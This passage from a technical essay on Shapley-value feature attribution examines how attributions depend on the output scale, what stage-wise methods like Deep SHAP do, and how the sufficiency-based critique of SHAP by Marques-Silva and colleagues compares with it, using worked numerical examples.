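| Share of feature 2 | 2.1 | 6.42 |

Feature 1 adds 1 when it joins first and subtracts 0.8 when it joins second. Squaring the output leaves the first contribution at 1 but changes the second to −4.16, because squaring enlarges differences between large outputs more than differences between small ones.

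If a feature's contributions all have the same sign, an increasing transformation can't change the sign of its share, because it can't change the sign of any difference. If the contributions have mixed signs, the share can change sign even when all the feature's interactions involve sets of equal size, a condition that does preserve the sign behind a gate. For example, in 3x₃ + 1.1x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ at (1, 1, 1), feature 1 appears only in pairs and has a share of 0.05. A gate would reduce that share by a third, but squaring the output changes it to −0.43.

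If the baseline is fixed and the log-odds are a sum of separate effects, each feature adds the same amount to the log-odds of every coalition, so its share has the same sign in log-odds and in probability.

Averaging over data removes this guarantee, as Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show for models with no interactions in their scores. They use logit and probit models, which convert a linear score to a probability, and derive formulas for two independent, normally distributed features. Suppose the score is 1 + x₁ + x₂, both features average zero, and their standard deviations are 2 and 1. For a probit model at (−0.1, 0.2), the formulas give:

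| | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Feature 1's share changes sign, and feature 1 becomes the more important of the two, because knowing x₁ removes much of the uncertainty about the score. The average score is positive, where the probability curve flattens out, so unusually low scores reduce the probability by more than unusually high scores raise it. Removing uncertainty therefore raises the average probability, even when x₁ is slightly below its average.

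Kumar and Chandran also consider the final yes-or-no decision. In their formulas, a tiny change in either feature that tips the decision from no to yes raises both features' shares by 1/2. A bank that uses one model both to estimate default rates and to accept or reject applicants could therefore need two explanations for the same applicant. Kumar and Chandran conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation.

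The choice of scale depends on what the explanation is for. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) find probabilities easier to explain to people without technical training. They also show that explaining a model's loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, can help. They trained a model to predict deaths from health surveys, then changed body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data. The error was hard to spot in attributions for the model's output. Attributions for the loss revealed it among people who had died, but not among survivors.

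Comparisons between attribution methods need the same care. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* requires all methods compared on one model to explain the same output. Otherwise, their attributions might differ only because the methods are explaining different outputs.

### Searching for a scale without interactions

A change of scale can remove interactions as well as create them. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 1. At (2, 3), with a baseline of zeros, its interaction was 6. On the scale ln(1 + v), the values 0, 2, 3 and 11 become 0, ln 3, ln 4 and ln 12. Since ln 3 + ln 4 = ln 12, the interaction is gone and each feature is credited with its solo effect.

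Jialai She's *Beyond Additivity* (2025) presents a method that searches for such a scale automatically. Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression (SISR) fits an increasing transformation T and one number for each feature, so that T(v(S)) is as close as possible to the sum of the numbers for the features in S. It gives coalitions the same weights that produce ordinary Shapley values in a least-squares fit. The method alternates between finding the best non-decreasing T for the current numbers and updating the numbers for the current T, setting all but the largest few to zero.

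SISR measures importance over a whole data set, so v is a model's performance when it uses only the features in S. Jialai She compared it with ordinary Shapley values on two performance scales for each of three data sets:

- For Boston house prices, the scales were the negative mean squared error and an exponential function of it. On the second scale, the ordinary share of distance to employment centres rose from minor to leading, and several features got negative shares, including location beside the Charles River.
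- For German credit data, the length of time at an address had a negative ordinary share, which became almost four times as large on an exponential scale. SISR gave it a score near zero on both.
- For diabetes data, changing from log-likelihood to likelihood made the ordinary share of the number of pregnancies negative. Many other features appeared almost as important as blood glucose.

SISR's scores changed little between the scales. These results are good evidence that ordinary shares depend on the scale, though the housing comparison used an extreme scale. On that scale, a set of features with a tenth of the largest error scored about 0.007, and a set with a fifth of the largest error scored about 0.00005, so only the most accurate sets had much influence.

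SISR's stability is weaker evidence that its scores are right, because the stability follows from the method's design. SISR can choose any increasing T, so the best fit depends only on how v ranks the coalitions, and an increasing transformation of v never changes that ranking.

SISR can therefore also hide a real interaction. For the values 0, 1, 3 and 2.2, and also for their squares, the only perfect fit gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of 1, even though feature 1 raises the output when it joins first and lowers it when it joins second. No increasing transformation can remove this interaction, because none can change the sign of either of feature 1's contributions. Jialai She argues that many apparent interactions are distortions of scale, and suggests adding real interactions to the method in future work.

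A further test used prostate cancer data, with v equal to R², the share of variance explained. The ordinary Shapley value ranked the spread of cancer to the seminal vesicles third, with more than 10% of the total importance, while SISR gave it almost none. In support of SISR, Jialai She notes that standard selection procedures drop this variable, and that it is far from statistically significant when the other variables are present. These checks concern only the full model. A feature that adds nothing to the full model can still receive a Shapley share for what it adds to smaller sets, so the larger share is not necessarily an error.

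### Explaining a model one stage at a time

An exact calculation treats a model as a single function, however many steps the model takes to compute its output. For large neural networks, it is much faster to explain each layer separately and combine the results. Lundberg and Lee proposed one such method, Deep SHAP, which builds on the earlier DeepLIFT.

At each stage, Deep SHAP computes every input's share of the stage's output and divides it by that input's change from its reference value. The result, called a multiplier, is the input's credit per unit of change. For each original feature, the method multiplies the multipliers along each path from the feature to the network's output, then adds the products. It multiplies this sum by the feature's change from its reference value to get the feature's attribution.

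Take x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, and suppose the model computes it as (x₁·x₂)·x₃:

1. The second stage multiplies u = x₁·x₂ by x₃. Both go from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2.
2. The first stage multiplies x₁ by x₂, and each gets half of the change in u.
3. The credit of 1/2 for u therefore gives 1/4 to x₁ and 1/4 to x₂.

The attributions are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, while the exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the model computes x₁·(x₂·x₃) instead, the attributions are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, although the function is the same. Chen and colleagues extend the method to chains of different kinds of models. They acknowledge that the extension doesn't guarantee implementation invariance, the property that equivalent models get equal attributions. They prove that efficiency holds at every stage, and that the attributions are exact if every stage is linear.

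The shares in this example match the Owen value for a box whose two base sides form a group. The analyst chose that group for the Owen value, but here the grouping comes from the order in which the model multiplies.

For a gated function g·x₃, where g is zero at the baseline, the second stage gives half of the output to g and half to the gate x₃. Every feature in g then gets half of its original share, so no sign can change. For g = x₁ + x₂ − 1.8x₁x₂, the stage-by-stage shares are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1 for the gate, while the exact shares are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.4. For the staircase light at (1, 1, 1), XOR is 0 both at the baseline and at the explained input, so both switches and the breaker get zero. The stage-by-stage calculation never uses the case where the breaker is on and only one switch is up.

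The same thing happens when the last stage transforms the output. For the values 0, 1, 3 and 2.2, squaring changes the final output from 2.2 to 4.84, so the method multiplies both shares by 2.2. Feature 1 gets +0.22 instead of its exact Shapley value, −1.58. With a single baseline, an increasing transformation therefore never changes the method's signs or ranking. If the method averages over many baselines, as Chen and colleagues recommend, the multiplier can differ between baselines, and the signs and ranking can change.

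*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT's results as biased estimates of Shapley values with a fixed baseline. Unlike sampling error, this bias doesn't shrink with more computation. In the journal version of their paper, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) say the same of their own method and present the bias as a tradeoff for speed.

They tested the method on a simulated lending system in which a fraud model and a credit model supply scores to a bank's model. Replacing the five features with the largest attributions, out of 22, changed the predictions about as much as replacing the top five picked by the best sampling methods, which took several orders of magnitude longer. This shows that the method finds influential features, but not that the sizes of their shares are right.

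Working in stages also lets companies explain a joint decision without revealing their models. The bank divides the credit between its own features and the two scores, and each scoring company divides its score's share among the features it used. An exact calculation would need access to all three models.

The applicant's explanation then depends on how the companies divide the work. Suppose a loan requires three conditions. If the bank checks all three, each gets 1/3 of the credit for an approval. If a scoring company combines two of them, those two get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2. For high-stakes decisions, Chen and colleagues suggest exact methods or models that people can interpret directly, but they note that neither is feasible when the models belong to different companies.

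## A feature that settles the output and receives zero

In the staircase example with a circuit breaker, the breaker had the largest share, although switching it off would not have changed the light. The reverse can also happen, so that a feature determines the output by itself and gets no credit. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show this with a decision tree that has two binary features:

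- If x₁ = 1, the output is 1.
- If x₁ = 0, the output is 3/2 when x₂ = 1 and −1/2 when x₂ = 0.

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and x₁ = 1 guarantees it whatever the value of x₂. If all four inputs are equally common and v averages over the absent features, the coalitions have these values:

| Features present | v |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| feature 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

Feature 1 adds 1/4 if it joins first and subtracts 1/4 if it joins second, so its share is 0. Feature 2 adds 1/2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its share is 1/4. Yet changing x₂ alone would leave the output at 1, while changing x₁ alone would raise it to 3/2.

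The zero comes from cancellation, as it did for XOR at (1, 1) with a fixed baseline. The solo effects are 1/4 and 1/2 and the interaction is −1/2, so listing the interaction separately would show the cancellation.

*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a general version in which the two outputs for x₁ = 0 are 1 + 2α and 1 − 6α. Feature 1 then gets a share of 0 and feature 2 gets a share of α, for any nonzero α. With α = 100, feature 2 gets a share of 100 because of the outputs 201 and −599, neither of which can occur while x₁ = 1.

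A fixed baseline doesn't reliably solve the problem. With the baseline (0, 0), feature 1 gets 1/2 and feature 2 gets 1, but with (0, 1), they get −1/2 and 0.

Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous function of two real-valued features that produces the same shares, 0 and α, at an input where the first feature again guarantees the output. So the effect doesn't depend on the tree's sudden jumps between outputs either.

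### Sufficient sets and relevance

The objection to these shares rests on a logical idea of explanation. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the explained input guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would end the guarantee. Researchers call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation.

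A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In the tree, {1} is the only minimal sufficient set, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. For models with numerical outputs, the user can choose a tolerance and treat outputs within it as equal.

We can also define a feature as relevant if and only if it belongs to a minimal set of features that we could change to get a different output. For an AND at (1, 1), changing either feature is enough, while for an OR at the same input we have to change both. A sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every one of these minimal sets, because otherwise the output could change while the features in the sufficient set stayed fixed.

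An irrelevant feature isn't necessarily a null feature. Feature 2 is irrelevant to the output at (1, 1), but it affects the tree's output when x₁ = 0, and it changes v when it joins first.

### Switches that separate credit from relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva list five ways in which Shapley values can disagree with relevance. They use Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and average over all inputs equally. Marques-Silva reports how many of the 65,536 functions of four variables have each problem for at least one input:

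| Problem | Functions affected |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero share | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature gets a larger share, in absolute value, than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% |
| The first and third problems occur for the same input | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature gets the largest share of all, in absolute value | 1.90% |

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that these problems can also occur in larger functions. They build these functions by adding one or two features that switch between simpler functions.

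For the first problem, the switch selects between two functions, and the second outputs 1 whenever the first does. In the explained input, the switch is set to the second function, and both functions output 0. Any features that guarantee 0 from the second function also guarantee it from the first, so no minimal sufficient set contains the switch. But the second function has a higher average output, so the switch raises v when it is added first. It never lowers v, so its share is positive.

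In the third problem, the switch selects between two copies of the same function, each with its own features. The explained input has the same values in both copies. Swapping the two copies' features in any coalition therefore gives a coalition with the same weight in which the switch makes the opposite contribution. These contributions cancel, so the switch's share is zero.

The smallest example outputs x₁ if x₃ = 0 and x₂ if x₃ = 1. At (1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so all three features are relevant. Their shares are 0.125, 0.375 and 0. Feature 3, the switch, adds 1/4 if it joins after feature 2 alone and subtracts 1/4 if it joins after feature 1 alone.

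For the last problem, the switch x₄ is a gate. The function outputs 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0. The first three features guarantee this output for either value of x₄, and they form the only minimal sufficient set. Each of them gets a Shapley value of about −0.12, while the irrelevant gate gets about 0.17.

The construction needs at least four features. With XOR behind a gate, averaging over absent features at the input (1, 1, 1) gives the gate 1/6 and each switch −5/24, so the gate's share is positive but smaller in absolute value than either switch's.

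The percentages in the table make the problems look more common than they are, because a function counts as affected if the problem occurs on just one of its 16 inputs. The last problem occurs in 1,664 of about a million combinations of function and input, or 0.16%. Most Boolean functions are also patterns that no one would train a model to learn.

The first problem is nearly universal but often harmless. The alarm sounds only when the system is on and a door is open. If the system is off and a door is open, the input is (0, 1) and the alarm is silent. With fair, independent features, the system gets −3/8 and the door gets +1/8. The door is irrelevant because the alarm can't sound while the system is off. Its positive share correctly reflects that an open door makes the alarm more likely to sound.

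### Replacing the average with a test of sufficiency

The critics' remedy keeps the Shapley formula and changes the value function:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the explained output, and 0 otherwise.

Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so v never falls. An irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so it is a null feature and its new share is zero. A relevant feature makes an insufficient set sufficient at least once, when it completes a minimal sufficient set, so its new share is positive.

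The table compares the two value functions at (1, 1). The averages assume that the features are fair and independent:

| Model | Minimal sufficient sets | Shares from averages | Shares from sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature tree | {1} | 0, 1/4 | 1, 0 |
| AND | {1, 2} | 3/8, 3/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| OR | {1} and {2} | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| XOR | {1, 2} | −1/4, −1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the tree, v is 1 for both coalitions that contain feature 1 and 0 for the other two, so feature 1 gets all the credit. For AND and XOR, only the full set is sufficient, so v is the same as for AND with a baseline of zeros. For OR, v is the same as it is with that baseline.

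The remedy also works for the larger examples. For the three-feature switch, the new shares are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Feature 2 gets the most because it belongs to both minimal sufficient sets. In the four-feature example, the first three features get 1/3 each and the gate gets 0.

These shares always add up to 1, so they don't account for the size of the output, and they have no signs. Both XOR features get 1/2 whether the light is on or off. AND, OR and XOR also get the same shares at (1, 1), although XOR's shares differed from AND's under averaging.

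Marques-Silva describes an intermediate version, in which v(S) is the probability that the output equals the explained output when only the features in S are fixed. For the tree, v takes the values 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 1, and the shares are 1/2 and 0. For a Boolean function, this probability is either the average output or 1 minus that average, so the shares either stay the same or change sign, and all five problems remain.

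This version removes one defect. In a three-feature tree from Létoffé and colleagues, x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, and other inputs lead to 0, 4 or 7. At the explained input (1, 1, 2), the shares computed from average outputs are 0 for x₁, 0.083 for x₂ and −0.5 for x₃. Marques-Silva shows that replacing the outputs 4 and 7 with 2 and 3 changes the shares to 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222.

If the outputs are quantities, this is fine, because the average has changed. But if they are code numbers for categories, the average is meaningless and the shares depend on an arbitrary choice of codes. The intermediate version gives 1/2, 0 and 0 in both cases.

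### What a guarantee leaves out

A test for sufficiency can fail to reflect large differences in influence. In both fever-and-cough models, only the two symptoms together guarantee the exact score of a patient who has both. Each symptom therefore gets 1/2 in both models, even though model B adds an extra 10 points for a cough.

The same happens in 100x₁ + x₂ with binary features at (1, 1), where each feature gets 1/2. If we treat outputs within 1 of each other as equal, x₁ alone becomes sufficient and gets all the credit. Averaging gives 50 and 1/2, which describes this model much better than either of the other two results.

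Shares based on sufficiency are also not additive across models. At (1, 1), the two features' shares are 1 and 0 for the model x₁, and 0 and 1 for the model x₂. For x₁ + x₂ they are 1/2 each, whereas additivity would require 1 each. The Shapley axioms still hold for the value function, but the sufficiency value function of the summed model is not the sum of the two models' value functions.

The critics acknowledge in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) that the sufficiency test treats all insufficient sets alike, even if one comes much closer to guaranteeing the output than another. Their alternative, AxFi, measures how many counterexamples a set of features rules out. A counterexample is an input with a different output, reached by changing a minimal set of features.

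In their example, any two of three features are sufficient, so the sufficiency test gives each feature 1/3. There is one counterexample that changes features 1 and 2, four that change features 1 and 3, and two that change features 2 and 3. Fixing either feature of a pair rules out that pair's counterexamples. Each pair therefore acts as an OR, and its two features share the credit equally. After dividing by the number of pairs, the scores are

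- feature 1: (1/2 + 4/2)/3 = 5/6
- feature 2: (1/2 + 2/2)/3 = 1/2
- feature 3: (4/2 + 2/2)/3 = 1.

The extra detail can take much longer to compute. For boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, AxFi averaged about 493 seconds per explanation on a data set of vehicles, compared with 0.001 seconds for SHAP. On single decision trees, AxFi took less than a hundredth of a second.

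### Comparing the rankings on trained models

Checking sufficiency exactly is impractical for large neural networks, so Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé check it on a sample of inputs in *The Explanation Game* (2025). Their program, nuSHAP, treats a set of features as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features has the same prediction. It then estimates the Shapley values from random joining orders.

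They compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 data sets, using 50 inputs from each table of data and 20 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both programs used the same samples. The comparison measured rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and here covers the top five features, with the most weight on the highest places. The table gives the average overlap when SHAP's features are ranked by absolute value, which is the fairer comparison because nuSHAP's scores have no signs:

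| Model | Data set and average overlap |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | adult 0.31, corral 0.50 |
| Decision tree | iris 0.84, mux6 0.69 |
| Nearest neighbours | connect_4 0.19, spambase 0.42, spectf 0.19 |
| Boosted trees | clean1 0.17, coil2000 0.08, dna 0.43 |
| Convolutional neural network | MNIST 0.00 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores. This conclusion is too strong for iris and mux6, and it does not reflect the variation within data sets. In the adult data set, for example, the overlap for individual inputs ranged from 0.05 to 0.88.

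They are also surprised that the overlap never reaches 1. The formula probably explains this. If it stops after five places and halves the weight at each one, two identical rankings score 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. With only four features, as in iris, they score 0.94. The highest overlaps in the results are 0.97 overall and 0.94 for iris, so the two programs probably produced identical rankings for some inputs.

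The zero for MNIST is also hard to interpret. The sampling is designed to keep the error in each score below 0.0015, but an image has 784 pixels whose scores add up to 1, so the average score is about 0.0013. Unless a few pixels get most of the credit, sampling error can change the pixels' ranking.

The sample creates another difficulty, so Marques-Silva and colleagues call these explanations "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". If only exact matches count and no other input in the sample shares any of the explained input's feature values, every feature is sufficient by itself. All features then get equal shares, as they do with conditional averaging.

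The experiment therefore shows that the two programs often rank features differently. Its only standard of correctness is nuSHAP's own definition, so it can't establish the claim by Marques-Silva and colleagues that SHAP's rankings are wrong.

The rankings can also be close. In one case from a data set on reoffending, Huang and colleagues found that SHAP, AxFi and a third score based on sufficient sets all gave the same top four features, though in different orders. The four were age, prison violations, prior offences and whether the crime was against property.

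### Departure from an average, or a guarantee

The Shapley axioms hold for both value functions, and the critics agree that Shapley's theory is sound. Marques-Silva blames only the choice of v. The dispute is about whether an attribution should explain why the output differs from its average or identify the features that guarantee the output.

The zero in the two-feature tree correctly describes feature 1's average effect on the expected output. Someone who knows neither feature expects an output of 3/4, and learning that x₁ = 1 raises this to 1. But someone who already knows that x₂ = 1 expects 5/4, and learning that x₁ = 1 lowers this to 1. Feature 1 settles the output in both cases, but the increase of 1/4 and the decrease of 1/4 average to zero.

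Létoffé and colleagues call shares misleading whenever an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero share or a relevant one gets zero. Their examples of such shares prove that averages don't measure relevance, but not that averages fail to measure what they are defined to measure. The causal argument for marginal averaging in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, for example, still stands.

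The critics have a stronger case about how people describe the shares. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an influential 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko say that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. Readers could easily take this to cover feature 2 in the tree, because changing it at (1, 1) has no effect. But the null-feature axiom covers only features that never change v.

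Huang and Marques-Silva disclose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected their paper in 2023, and they recommend reading the public reviews. The rejection doesn't affect the examples, because readers can check the shares by hand.

Létoffé and colleagues also quote a 2025 paper by He and Shaposhnik that defends SHAP. He and Shaposhnik acknowledge that studies have found limitations, but point to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and its role in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour. That is a fair answer to an argument from citations, but it doesn't show whether the shares were useful in making those discoveries.

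They also argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. This is reasonable for any study that treated a share near zero as evidence that a feature did not matter to a prediction, but it goes too far for studies that use the shares only to describe how predictions differ from an average.
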